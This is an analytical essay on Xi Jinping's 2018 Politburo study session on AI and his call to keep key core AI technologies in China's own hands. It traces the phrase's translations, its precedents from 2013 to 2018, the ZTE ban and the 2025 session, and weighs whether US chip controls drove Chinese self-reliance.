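# Xi Jinping's 2018 call to keep core AI technologies "firmly in our own hands"

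## What Xi was reported to have said on 31 October 2018

On 31 October 2018 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told the party's top officials at a closed meeting that China must keep the key core technologies of artificial intelligence (AI) firmly in its own hands. The state news agency Xinhua reported on the meeting the same day. Later writers have cited the statement as an early sign of China's drive to make its own AI chips (processors for training or running AI models) and its own foundational software (operating systems, databases, compilers and AI frameworks). That drive has continued under United States export controls, which ban or require licenses for the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers.

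### The session and its record

The meeting was a study session of the Politburo, the body of some two dozen officials who lead the party. At such a session, an outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi then speaks. *Translation* (2018), by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, opens with the scholar Yiyi Lu's account of how leaders also use these sessions to send signals to lower officials, build agreement among themselves, make policy easier to carry out and improve their own image. It was the first time Xi had gathered the Politburo to study AI, according to *Develop and control*, in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.

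The lecturer was Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He also sat on a new advisory committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the plan on 20 July 2017 (English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). According to the South China Morning Post, the plan aimed for China to match the leading powers in AI by 2020, lead in certain aspects by 2025 and be the world's leading AI power by 2030, when its AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about US$143 billion) annually. Xinhua gave Gao's lecture only one sentence, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Xi's speech drew on his advice.

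Xinhua's report is a readout (an official news report of a closed meeting), not a transcript. DigiChina's *Forum* on a later session still describes it as the most extensive public account of the 2018 session. Xinhua paraphrased the speech in long paragraphs that begin with phrases like "stressed that" or "pointed out that", and used quotation marks only for a metaphor or two, such as the "no man's land" beyond the frontier of AI research. Readers therefore have the party's approved version of Xi's message but cannot tell which words he actually spoke.

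Xi may well have said more than Xinhua printed. 市科技系统主题教育领导小组办公室's *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a collection of his remarks on science and technology for a party education campaign, includes passages under the same date that are not in the readout. In one, Xi compares AI to a double-edged sword and recalls the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. These passages are less certain than the remarks in the readout, because the collection appeared more than four years after the session and its editors cite only "the speech" as their source. The collection and the readout agree closely where they overlap.

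### The sentence in Chinese

The 2023 collection gives the sentence as 确保人工智能关键核心技术牢牢掌握在自己手里. Here 确保 is "ensure", 人工智能 is "artificial intelligence", 关键核心技术 is "key core technologies", 牢牢 is "firmly", and 掌握在自己手里 is "hold in one's own hands". The Chinese sentence has no word for "our". English translators reasonably add it, since the paragraph begins with "we must" and mentions "our country" shortly before. The verb 掌握 is also broader than "hold". It is the ordinary word for mastering a skill or a body of knowledge, so having a stock of imported equipment would hardly count.

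A shorter version without the word for AI, 确保关键核心技术牢牢掌握在自己手里, also circulates. The longer wording is correct, since DigiChina's translation of the readout and Xinhua's English report both have "AI" at this point. Without that word, the sentence is hard to tell from what Xi had been saying about technology in general since 2013.

The clause comes at the end of a long sentence about how to pursue key core technologies. Officials are to start from actual problems, strengthen innovation capacity across the board, speed up work on a system of shared key technologies for AI, and deal quickly with weak points. The Chinese for "weak points" is 短板, the short stave that limits how much water a barrel can hold. DigiChina translated this last instruction as paying attention to "the structure of our shortcomings", which seems to be a mistake, because 布局, the word translated as "structure", is used here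 as a verb meaning "to deploy" or "to position". The correct reading makes it clearer that Xi called for technology in China's own hands directly after conceding that China was weak in some places.

Just before this, Xi had discussed basic theory. He said scientists should venture into the "no man's land" and seek breakthroughs in AI's theories, methods, tools and systems, so that China would be at the front in theoretical research and occupy the high ground in key core technologies. Here he was demanding that China lead, whereas in the clause about China's own hands he was demanding that it not depend on others. A country that makes everything itself can still be a generation behind, and one that publishes the world's best research may do it on machines it has to buy abroad.

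The call to keep core AI technologies "firmly in our own hands", which later writers picked out, is one clause in one paragraph of the readout. Xi then said China should use its vast quantities of data and large market, let demand set the direction of research, and turn AI into products and services. He also called for many kinds of training platforms and a reserve of younger specialists. The rest of the speech, which takes up most of the readout, dealt with economic growth, public services, city management and risk.

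### What counts as a key core technology

"Key core technologies" is a standing official term, not one Xi coined for AI. It refers to technologies that others depend on and that a foreign supplier could withhold, and there is no fixed list of them. The fear behind the term is easy to find in Chinese policy research. In *关键核心技术攻关的案例研究与启示*, a study of how past efforts to master such technologies succeeded, Han (2025) wrote that others still control many of these technologies, that this has become a hidden danger to China's development, and that states increasingly use a technological lead as a means of sanction.

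Xi came closest to a definition on 19 April 2016, in a speech on cybersecurity and the internet that the 2023 collection reproduces at length. He was defining "core technology" (核心技术), without the word "key", and he divided it into three categories:

- basic and general-purpose technology;
- asymmetric or "trump card" technology, for which the Chinese word (杀手锏) is the name of a weapon kept back for a decisive blow;
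- frontier and disruptive technology.

These categories group technologies by what they do for whoever has them, not by product. An AI chip would fit under basic technology, and a new way of training models might count as disruptive, but these are inferences. In the 2018 readout, Xi did not apply the categories to AI or say which AI technologies he had in mind.

The 2016 speech also helps clarify what Xi meant by "own hands". He compared an internet company that relies heavily on foreign core components to a house built on someone else's foundations, which may not stand up to a storm however large and handsome it is. Yet he rejected shutting the door and starting from scratch. He wanted officials to work out which technologies China could import as long as they were secure and controllable, which it could import and then improve, which it could develop with partners, and which it had to create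 itself. If he still thought this way in 2018, and nothing in the readout suggests otherwise, the sentence covers the technologies China cannot risk losing access to and does not call for making every part of every AI system at home.

### The sentence in English

People who followed the session in English saw the sentence in several translations, and some did not see it at all. DigiChina's full translation has AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Xinhua's shorter English report, which the regional news site 东北网 reposted as *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018), has "securely kept in our own hands". The meaning is the same, but Xinhua's English editors put the phrase in quotation marks and gave it its own paragraph, which makes it look like a verbatim statement. In the full readout, it comes at the end of a long passage of reported speech.

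The South China Morning Post changed the meaning by reporting that China could keep the technology firmly in its hands "by leveraging" its massive data and huge market potential. In the Chinese text and DigiChina's translation, data and market size appear in the next sentence, on applications, as advantages for developing products. The newspaper's version suggests that China already had what it needed to secure these technologies, while the Chinese text presents the demand alongside the country's weak points.

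Two other state outlets left the sentence out. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), in the English-language newspaper China Daily, reports Xi calling only for "a good command of key core technologies". *President Xi demands 'all-round efforts' for improving AI innovation capability* (2018), from the state broadcaster CGTN, follows the readout closely through this paragraph. It includes the instructions to start from problems and to develop applications in response to demand, but omits the text between them, where the sentence appears.

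There is little reason to read intent into this. Xinhua published the sentence in English by the next day, so nobody was hiding it from foreigners, and the editors at China Daily and CGTN also dropped the passage on AI's risks. DigiChina's editors remarked that official media often give much less detail in English than in Chinese. However, all three official English reports omit the phrase about weak points. A reader who relied on them saw a confident call for innovation and leadership, but not the admission of weakness that explains why Xi wanted the technologies in China's "own hands".

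### An instruction without a list

The sentence is phrased as an order, though in later quotation it can sound like a promise to the world that China would free itself from foreign technology. The quoted words close a longer sentence that begins with 要, "must" or "should", the usual start of an instruction in Chinese official prose, and the people in a position to act on it were officials. The readout ends with an instruction to leading cadres at all levels to study the frontier of science and technology, coordinate better and increase policy support. This fits Lu's point that study sessions are a way of signalling to lower ranks. Xi attached no deadline, budget or responsible ministry to the order, and the dated targets for Chinese AI remained those of the 2017 plan.

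The readout also does not specify which technologies he meant. It does not mention chips, semiconductors, operating systems, AI frameworks or any other foundational software. Its closest references to hardware are to supercomputing, listed among the things driving AI forward, and "intelligent information infrastructure", described as a need of the economy. Its closest reference to software is the word "tools" in the passage on research. When Xi next led a Politburo session on AI, in April 2025, he did call for better domestic AI chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

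The readout does not mention the United States either. Xi spoke of gaining the initiative in "global science and technology competition" without naming a competitor. The South China Morning Post put his remarks in the context of American complaints about intellectual property and state-sponsored industrial plans. It also cited a Beijing commentator, Zhang Lifan, who took the speech as proof that Xi still believed in "self-reliance", the aim of being able to make essential technology without foreign suppliers. The term does not appear in the readout, but Zhang's interpretation is reasonable, and it carries some weight because he made it at the time, without hindsight.

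China also signalled openness in the same weeks. In a letter to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018, also in the 2023 collection, Xi offered to work with other countries on AI's development and security and to share the results. The South China Morning Post read the conference's tone as an attempt to calm foreign fears of Chinese dominance. The letter and the October speech had different audiences, and they do not strictly conflict, since a government can welcome joint research and still want protection against a supplier refusing to sell to it.

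### Possession and controllability

Later, in the readout's section on public services and government, Xi also called for ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), in DigiChina's translation. In the readout, this demand comes between a call to analyse and prevent the potential risks of AI and a call for research on the legal, ethical and social questions it raises. In the 2023 collection, it follows a list of possible harms: changes to employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to international norms. It is easy to confuse with the demand about China's own hands, but it concerns AI's behaviour and effects rather than who possesses the technology. Meeting one demand would not ensure the other was met, since a system built entirely from Chinese parts could still behave in ways its operators cannot control, and a foreign system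 that works as intended could suddenly become unavailable.

Chinese officials use another set phrase, "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控), for technology free of foreign dependence or interference. It is easy to confuse with the demand about risk because both contain the word 可控 ("controllable"). Xi had applied the phrase to key core technologies nine days earlier, on a visit to the appliance maker Gree, but it does not appear in the readout of the AI session. The South China Morning Post headline, with its "develop and control", similarly conflates the two ideas in English.

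They overlap on national security. The readout's passage on risk includes a call to protect it, and the 2023 collection adds a request for more study of how AI affects national security and the keeping of state secrets. An official could reasonably consider a foreign component in a sensitive system a national security risk, but Xi did not make that connection in either text.

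## Earlier uses of the same words, 2013 to 2018

For more than five years before the AI session, Xi had been telling officials and scientists to keep important technology in China's own hands. The table gives his main statements, with the Chinese wording from the 2023 collection of his remarks compiled by 市科技系统主题教育领导小组办公室, a party education office in a city's science administration.

| Date and occasion | Key words | Technology meant |
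|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2013, science delegates to the national political advisory body | 只有把核心技术掌握在自己手中, "only by holding core technologies in our own hands" | Core technology in general, defence technology above all |
| 30 September 2013, Politburo study session on innovation | 关键技术是买不来的, "key technology cannot be bought" | None named |
| 20 December 2013, written comment on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering | 受制于人, "controlled by others" | Operating systems and information infrastructure |
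| 9 June 2014, members of the academies of sciences and engineering | 把关键技术掌握在自己手里, "hold key technologies in our own hands" | None named |
| 9 October 2016, Politburo study session on the internet | 国产自主可控替代计划, "plan for domestic, autonomous and controllable substitutes" | Core chips, operating systems, high-performance computing, mobile and quantum communications |
| 24 April 2018, Three Gorges dam | 真正的大国重器，一定要掌握在自己手里, "a great power's true heavy instruments must be in our own hands" | Large engineering projects, core and key technologies |
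| 26 April 2018, chip maker in Wuhan | 在芯片技术上实现重大突破, "achieve major breakthroughs in chip technology" | Chips, especially memory |
| 28 May 2018, members of the two academies | 只有把关键核心技术掌握在自己手中, "only by holding key core technologies in our own hands" | High-end chips, basic software and hardware, machine tools and others |
| 13 July 2018, party commission on the economy | 把科技发展主动权牢牢掌握在自己手里, "hold the initiative in technological development firmly in our own hands" | Key core technologies, none named |

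### Technology that cannot be bought

In March 2013 Xi said that everyone abroad had wanted to sell China technology when it was weak, but that nobody did now that it had developed, for fear of making it bigger and stronger. Even fairly normal technology imports faced restrictions, he said. He argued that China should have no illusions about buying advanced technology and could guarantee its economic and defence security only by holding core technologies itself. He added that China could not close itself off from the world.

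That September, at a Politburo study session on innovation, he also blamed China's own habits, saying the country put its effort into importing technology and too little into absorbing it, so it fell behind and imported again. He used the full term "key core technologies" there, five years before he applied it to AI. In August he had been more pessimistic, telling the science ministry that China could not catch up in some core technologies even by 2050.

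The December 2013 comment, a reply to a proposal, is the earliest of these statements to name a kind of foundational software. Xi wrote that the importance of operating systems was obvious and that China had to end its dependence on others for some key technologies and equipment as soon as possible. He asked for a development strategy with a timetable. Edward Snowden had exposed American electronic surveillance six months earlier, and Microsoft was about to end support for Windows XP, which many Chinese offices still used. Either could have prompted the proposal, but Xi did not mention either one in his comment.

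Xi's speech of 9 June 2014 comes closest to the 2018 sentence. He called first for a strong system to supply shared key technologies, then for major breakthroughs, and finally for China to hold key technologies in its own hands. The October 2018 sentence follows the same sequence for AI, but calls for quick work on weak points instead of major breakthroughs. The vocabulary and order are so similar that whoever drafted the later speech probably worked from this passage or a later text based on it.

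### Chips and operating systems before 2018

Xi had named chips as a key core technology by October 2015. Explaining the party's proposals for the next five-year plan, he listed high-end general-purpose chips and chip-making equipment first among the technologies that existing national projects were meant to master. In the April 2016 speech that divided core technology into three categories, he complained that Chinese companies "lacked chips and soul" (缺芯少魂), where "soul" is industry slang for the operating system. He noted that Microsoft's Windows and Intel's processors had succeeded as a pair, and suggested that Chinese companies form an alliance for high-end chips.

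In June 2013 Xi congratulated the builders of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest and ran on Intel processors. In February 2015 the US Department of Commerce added the military university that built it, and three national supercomputing centres, to its Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to. The department then refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2. In his May 2018 speech Xi praised another supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, for running on Chinese chips.

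Xi also made this demand regularly at Politburo study sessions. At the session on the internet in October 2016, he called for faster replacement of foreign products with domestic ones. At one on big data in December 2017, he called for breakthroughs in the core technologies of big data and an "autonomous and controllable" industry around them. Four months later, an American action made Chinese dependence on foreign chips front-page news.

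### The ban on ZTE

On 16 April 2018 the US Department of Commerce announced that it was barring American companies from supplying ZTE, a Shenzhen maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones, for seven years. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American equipment to Iran in breach of US sanctions, and had agreed to a settlement that suspended such a ban as long as it complied with the terms. The department found that ZTE had then made false statements about disciplining the employees involved, most of whom had received their full bonuses. Legally, the ban punished ZTE for breaking that agreement and was not a measure against Chinese chips or AI.

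The ban covered components, software and technical help. ZTE's phones ran on Google's Android, and many used processors from the American company Qualcomm. Its network equipment used American optical parts. ZTE could not replace all of these quickly, and on 9 May it announced that its main operations had stopped.

On 13 May President Donald Trump, then in a trade dispute with China, said that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. In June the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept American-appointed compliance monitors for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July. ZTE's survival had depended on that decision because no Chinese supplier had been able to replace its American ones.

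### What Xi said between April and July 2018

Eight days after the ban was announced, Xi said at the Three Gorges dam that core and key technologies could not be obtained by begging for alms. Two days later he visited a memory chip maker in Wuhan, where he compared chips to the human heart and said that a body with a weak heart is not strong, however large it is. At a fibre-optics company the same day, he recalled that China had built its atomic bomb, missiles and satellite under foreign blockade, and said it should again "cast aside illusions" and rely on itself.

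*Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* (2018), a commentary from New America, the Washington think tank that then hosted DigiChina, found a "siege mentality" in these remarks and read them as a refusal to retreat under American pressure. It asked which illusions Xi wanted China to give up. In a March 2013 speech, he had used the same word for the hope that foreigners would sell China their advanced technology, which suggests an answer. He had also used the line about alms before, at a research institute in Xi'an in 2015. His visit to a chip maker in the second week of the ZTE ban is therefore better evidence than his language that he was responding to events. However, he mentions neither ZTE nor the United States in the remarks from the tour printed in the 2023 collection.

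Xi's speech of 28 May 2018 is the most useful guide to what he might have meant by AI's key core technologies in October. He told the academies that China still had prominent bottlenecks in machine tools, high-end chips, basic software and hardware, development platforms, basic algorithms, basic components and basic materials. He concluded that the country's dependence on others for key core technologies had not fundamentally changed. AI systems need chips, software, platforms and algorithms, but he was describing Chinese technology as a whole. He mentioned AI itself mainly as a new technology to spread through the economy. Although he counted high-end chips among the bottlenecks, his list of recent Chinese achievements included a domestically developed deep-learning chip that had reached commercial use.

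He then repeated, almost word for word, his statement from 2013 and 2014 that China could guarantee its economic, defence and other security only by holding these technologies in its own hands. In the sentence before this, the Chinese text says that China cannot get core technologies by asking, buying or begging. The English text, *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), softens this to a warning that they "may not be available when needed".

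DigiChina translated the speech after *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, printed it in March 2021, and its introduction wrongly calls the text "previously unreleased". The party newspaper, *People's Daily*, had carried the speech on 29 May 2018, so the list of bottlenecks was public in Chinese well before the AI session. The official English press gave less detail. *Xi calls for breakthrough in technology* (Hu, 2018), published in China Daily the day after the speech, mentioned "fields subject to other countries' control" but not chips or software.

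In July Xi told the party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which he chairs, that China's ability to create key core technologies was still far behind the world's best. He asked for a national system for developing them that would draw on both the market and the state, with leading companies working alongside universities and research institutes. The meeting took place on the day the Department of Commerce lifted the ZTE ban, presumably by coincidence.

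### A lecture and a listing in October

In October 2018, the month of the AI session, a scientist applied the lesson of ZTE to AI in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is the text of that lecture by Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He said that American companies had the advantage in AI chips, servers, operating systems, open-source algorithms and cloud services. No Chinese company was in the top ten of a ranking of more than 100 AI chip companies.

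Tan argued that the ban on ZTE showed why China needed its own "core, high and foundational" technologies. The phrase is the name of a long-running state programme for core electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and foundational software. He warned that Chinese AI could become "hollowed out", with successful applications built on other people's technology, and proposed a new version of the programme for AI. It would cover low-energy AI chips, machine learning techniques, the software and hardware platforms for running them, and longer-term research such as brain-computer interfaces.

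Tan's lecture was much more specific than Xinhua's report of the AI session, but it is not a reliable guide to what Xi left out, because Tan was speaking to a different body. Gao Wen gave the lecture to the Politburo. Tan's lecture does show that a senior scientist was drawing the link between ZTE and AI chips for national leaders that month. He wanted China to "innovate amidst openness" rather than isolate itself, and he gave as much weight to basic research, where he counted 1,325 high-quality American AI papers against 248 Chinese ones.

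On Monday 29 October, two days before Xi addressed the Politburo, the US Department of Commerce announced that it was adding another Chinese chip company, the state-backed memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua, to the Entity List from the next day. It said that Jinhua's new factory, probably using technology of American origin, threatened the American companies that supplied memory chips for US military systems. The listing threatened Jinhua's supply of American chip-making equipment, a new example of the dependence Xi had been describing. It is unlikely to have shaped the session much, because the topic and the lecturer must have been settled earlier. A late addition to the speech is possible, but there is no sign of one in the readout.

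### A stock phrase or a response to pressure

The earlier statements make it hard to read the October sentence as Xi's answer to ZTE and Jinhua. Every important part of the sentence was in use by 2014, when ZTE was still buying American parts freely, and the big data session shows that Xi was likely to make a similar demand about any digital technology the Politburo studied. He would probably have said something similar about AI even without the ZTE ban.

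The dates suggest that American pressure led Xi to use the phrase more often. In the 2023 collection, he speaks of holding technology, or the initiative in developing it, in China's "own hands" on two occasions in 2013 and 2014. He does not use the phrase again until the Three Gorges visit, and then uses it on five occasions in just over six months, ending with the AI session. He adds "firmly" (牢牢) only in May 2018. The count is rough because the editors chose which remarks to include, and other pressures were building that spring, including American tariffs and complaints about Chinese industrial policy. Still, a gap of almost four years that ends eight days after the ZTE announcement is hard to attribute to chance.

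Xi most likely applied an old demand to AI when the ZTE ban had made it urgent. The demand itself was partly a response to older foreign restrictions. Western governments had limited sales of military and advanced technology to China for decades, and Xi was complaining about such limits in March 2013. He cannot have been responding to the American controls aimed specifically at advanced AI chips, which came four years after he spoke to the Politburo.

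## How the sentence came to be cited as foreshadowing

Observers linked Xi's sentence to self-reliance within hours and to chips within six weeks. They were thinking of the ZTE ban and older Chinese plans, since the United States did not restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole until October 2022.

### Readings from 2018 and 2019

On the day of the session, Bishop (2018) wrote in his China newsletter (*Politburo signals more support for economy*) that Xi wanted the country to seize "the commanding heights of AI" and develop its own core technologies to become self-reliant. He thought the party saw AI as the main technology battleground of the future.

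On 7 December 2018, DigiChina's *China’s Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI’s Core* linked the sentence to chips. It quoted the sentence to show that the Chinese government "wants independence from international suppliers", and discussed it alongside Tan's lecture and the ZTE ban. Its evidence that this included chips was the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which admitted that China lacked major original results in high-end chips and called for breakthroughs in several kinds of AI chip. The plan is better evidence than the readout that Chinese leaders counted chips among AI's core technologies in 2018, because it deals specifically with AI and because Gao Wen, the session's lecturer, sat on its advisory committee.

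The DigiChina writers did not foresee a break with foreign chip makers. They noted that all of China's leading AI chip designers had signed up with TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, and called Taiwan's skill in this field "China's secret weapon". They evidently thought China could become more independent while Taiwan still made its best chips.

Gregory Allen gave the sentence a fuller reading in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, after four trips to China. He quoted Xi's demands that China occupy the high ground and hold core AI technologies in its own hands, and concluded that China's leaders wanted "both world leadership and self-reliance in AI technology". He thought Xi was repeating the conclusions of the 2017 plan and of Made in China 2025, an industrial policy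 from 2015. Allen also quoted the phrase about shortcomings, which the official English reports had left out.

Allen's report drew its discussion of chips and software mainly from his meetings in China, where the weaknesses raised most often were top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. Reading "key core technologies" as only chips and software therefore leaves out talent and technical standards, which the people he met also saw as weaknesses. Allen pointed out that none of the most popular machine-learning frameworks came from China, and he quoted a Chinese government think tank's complaint that domestic AI products relied mainly on Google and Microsoft. He found that Chinese leaders wanted to keep their access to foreign technology for the time being and saw independence as a long-term goal.

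### Few citations after the chip controls

It is hard to find writers who quoted the sentence after October 2022. Journalists had newer lines to use. Silicon UK's *Chinese President Xi Urges Tech Independence* quoted Xi's call, made days after the controls appeared, to "win the battle" for strategically important technologies. TechCentral's *Xi calls for Chinese tech self-reliance amid US tension* (2023) covered a February 2023 Politburo session at which he called for solving problems in key fields "from the bottom up". An opinion article in Nikkei Asia (2026) went back further than the AI session, to Xi's March 2013 remark about mastering core technology.

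Allen chose other quotations when he returned to the subject in 2023 in *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. His survey of what Chinese leaders said after the ZTE ban does not include the AI session. He preferred blunter speeches by Xi, such as one from September 2020 that compared the need for technological independence with China's nuclear weapons programme.

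The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, is a partial exception. It treats the 2018 session as a step in a "seven-year evolution" that ended with the Politburo's second AI session. It says Xi emphasised "sovereignty over key technologies", which is a fair paraphrase of the sentence, but it quotes directly only from other parts of the readout.

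The early citations predate the chip controls, so they were made without hindsight, but they are also not claims that Xi foreshadowed a response to those controls. That claim depends on reading the 2018 sentence alongside what Xi said in 2025.

### The April 2025 study session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. According to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), AI was the only subject in science and technology to get a second session. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. Xinhua again published a readout, and Xi was more specific than in 2018. In CSET's translation, he called on China to master "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software" and to build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware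 and software.

| Subject | 2018 readout | 2025 readout |
|---|---|---|
| What China must hold firmly (牢牢掌握) | AI's key core technologies | The initiative in AI's development and governance |
| Core technologies named | None | High-end chips and foundational software |
| Weak points | Mentioned, with no field given | Basic theory and key core technologies |
| Independence | "In our own hands" | Self-reliance (自立自强), in the headline; "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software |
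| Advantages | Data and market size | Data and market size, plus a complete industrial system and many uses for AI |
| Risk | AI must be "secure, reliable, and controllable" | The same phrase, plus monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Competition in science and technology | Help for poorer countries and common rules for AI |

Much of this is repetition. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk found the same worries about basic research and foundational technology, and the same confidence in China's data and market, in both readouts. The wording in 2025 was often longer or more exact. The contributor considered the passage on international engagement entirely new and noted that the emphasis on applications had moved up to the headline.

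The words 牢牢掌握, "firmly hold", appear in both readouts, but in 2018 Xi wanted China to hold the technologies themselves, while in 2025 he wanted it to hold the initiative in developing and governing AI. In 2025 he dealt with chips and software in a separate passage about research.

Xi also said in 2025 that China still had "shortcomings and weaknesses in basic theories and key core technologies", in the translation by Interpret: China, a CSIS project. By his own account, China had not yet done what he asked for in 2018. The admission does not show how large the gap was, and it follows a claim that China's overall strength in AI had made a "comprehensive and systematic leap". CSET's translation omits the admission, probably by accident, because in the next sentence Xi tells officials to face "disparities" he has not mentioned. The Chinese text on a Zhejiang provincial government website includes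 it. As in 2018, some people who followed the session in English missed the admission of weakness.

The two readouts are easy to confuse because Xinhua published both, and in each Xi speaks about key core technologies at a Politburo session on AI. Someone summarising them together could easily write that Xi called in 2018 for China to have its own AI chips and foundational software. That would credit him with singling out AI chips four years before the American controls, but the readout that mentions AI chips came two and a half years after the controls. Xi's May 2018 speech on China's bottlenecks is the right source for his views on chips that year.

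The Jamestown article shows how writers can read later goals into the earlier speech. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Its author calls Xi's 2018 remarks a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". Xi did call for disruptive breakthroughs at the frontier of research, but a government can want those without having AGI in mind. The case for reading chips into the speech is stronger, since Xi and the State Council had both named them by 2018.

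### What specialists made of the 2025 session

DigiChina asked specialists for their views within days of the session. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was struck by how consistent the readout was with earlier party messages on AI, even though the technology had changed greatly. She noted that it did not mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or AGI. She also saw the choice of Zheng, whose field was not booming at the time, as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in these developments.

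Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute focused on the passage about chips and software. He called it "a direct response" to American policies and to what Chinese leaders probably saw as an existential threat from falling behind in AI. As an example of those policies, he cited the AI Diffusion Framework, a planned US rule that he said would give Washington a veto over where countries could develop and deploy advanced AI.

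Toner was judging the whole readout and Triolo was explaining one passage, so they disagree less than it seems. Triolo's explanation fits the timing, but Xi had already made much the same demand for chips and operating systems at the 2016 session on the internet, before the threat Triolo describes. American policy may well explain why Xi brought the demand into a session on AI. This is a reasonable inference, but the readout does not mention the United States.

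Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, objected to treating China as a special case. He saw its investment in AI as part of a worldwide pattern in which governments respond to economic volatility, shifting alliances and new technology. This pattern helps explain why many countries now want their own AI systems. It explains Xi's choice of chips and foundational software less well, and Neville himself listed "US-led semiconductor controls" among the pressures behind the speech.

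Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the session showed that Xi had not changed his strategy after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models had impressed the world that winter. In Loke's reading, he still wanted strong state support, with the market delivering the breakthroughs. This supports Toner's view, since a leader who wanted self-reliance only because he feared falling behind might have relaxed a little after DeepSeek.

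### The foreshadowing argument

The claim that Xi's sentence foreshadowed China's later drive for its own chips and software has three premises:

1. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China must hold AI's key core technologies itself.
2. Those technologies include AI chips and foundational software.
3. China later set out to make both, in pursuit of the same aim.

The 2018 readout is enough to establish the first premise. The premise about chips and software is an inference, but the 2017 plan, the May 2018 speech and Tan's lecture all support it. The word "later" is the problem, because China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and Xi was asking for domestic chips and operating systems in 2016. His 2018 sentence could not foreshadow a drive that had already begun. At most, it was an early sign that the drive would extend to AI, though the State Council had already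 called for AI chips in 2017.

Whether the argument succeeds also depends on what "foreshadowed" means. If it means that Xi stated an aim that China later pursued, the claim is true but modest, because he had been stating the same aim for technology in general since 2013.

Xi gave an instruction and made no forecast about American policy or Chinese industry, so the sentence was not foreshadowing if that means predicting what would happen. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, came closer to a prediction in April 2018, when he said that Americans controlled the chip market and asked what would happen "if they stop selling". In Allen's 2023 account, Chinese leaders came to believe after the ZTE ban that harsher American measures were inevitable, but the timing, breadth and sophistication of the October 2022 controls still surprised them.

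A stronger claim is that the sentence caused later policy. This is possible, since officials do act on what Xi says at study sessions. The ChinaTalk contributor cites a 2019 session on blockchain, which the industry ministry quoted in its guidance on the technology two years later. Neither Allen nor the Jamestown article cites a similar ministry document that quotes the 2018 sentence as a reason for supporting AI chips. The ChinaTalk contributor also argues that the sessions usually "solidify and broadcast" views the leader already holds. Preparing for a session can take more than three months and include as many as three dress rehearsals, so new policy is unlikely to begin at one. The sentence may have encouraged officials, but there is no good evidence that Chinese policy would have been different without it.

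### Did American controls drive self-reliance?

Writers usually bring up China's early statements as part of a larger dispute over whether American controls created its drive for self-reliance. If they did, the United States helped to produce the competitor it feared. If China was going to pursue self-reliance anyway, the controls did the United States much less harm. A middle position is that the drive was China's own but American pressure sped it up.

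Few specialists argue outright that the controls created the drive for self-reliance. Wendy Chang, Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi come closest in *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (2025), published by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. They call the emphasis on AI sovereignty "a relatively recent turn" and write that official documents used to call for international cooperation. They say that once Washington set out to constrain China's AI industry, many people in China began calling for one that could withstand sanctions. The readouts fit this account, since Xi named chips and an autonomous system in the 2025 readout but not in the 2018 one.

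However, a government can call for cooperation and still want self-reliance. Xi called for both in 2018 and said more about each in 2025. The three authors also date China's chip fund to 2014 and write that American controls "reinforced" a conviction Beijing already held. Their evidence suggests that the controls changed how much priority Beijing gave to self-reliance in AI, but not that they created the aim.

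Allen argued the opposite in his 2023 report, writing that China's response "had already been underway for years" when the October 2022 controls were imposed and that the decisive moment was the ZTE ban. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper published a series on 35 technologies for which China depended critically on foreign suppliers, seven of them directly related to semiconductors. Chinese companies began to stockpile chips and chip-making equipment. In July 2020 the State Council exempted most chip companies from most import duties and corporate profit taxes, and that October the party's Central Committee made technological self-sufficiency a "strategic pillar" of development. A senior American official told CSIS that "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" before the controls.

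The quotation is the weakest part of this case because it comes from an unnamed official of the government that imposed the controls. The Chinese policies are much stronger evidence because they all predate October 2022. However, they mostly show what the state wanted, and companies had their own reasons to keep buying better foreign chips. According to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, Beijing began systematically directing firms to "use domestic" chips only after years of struggling with the American controls. The controls may have changed Chinese companies' purchases more than their government's goals.

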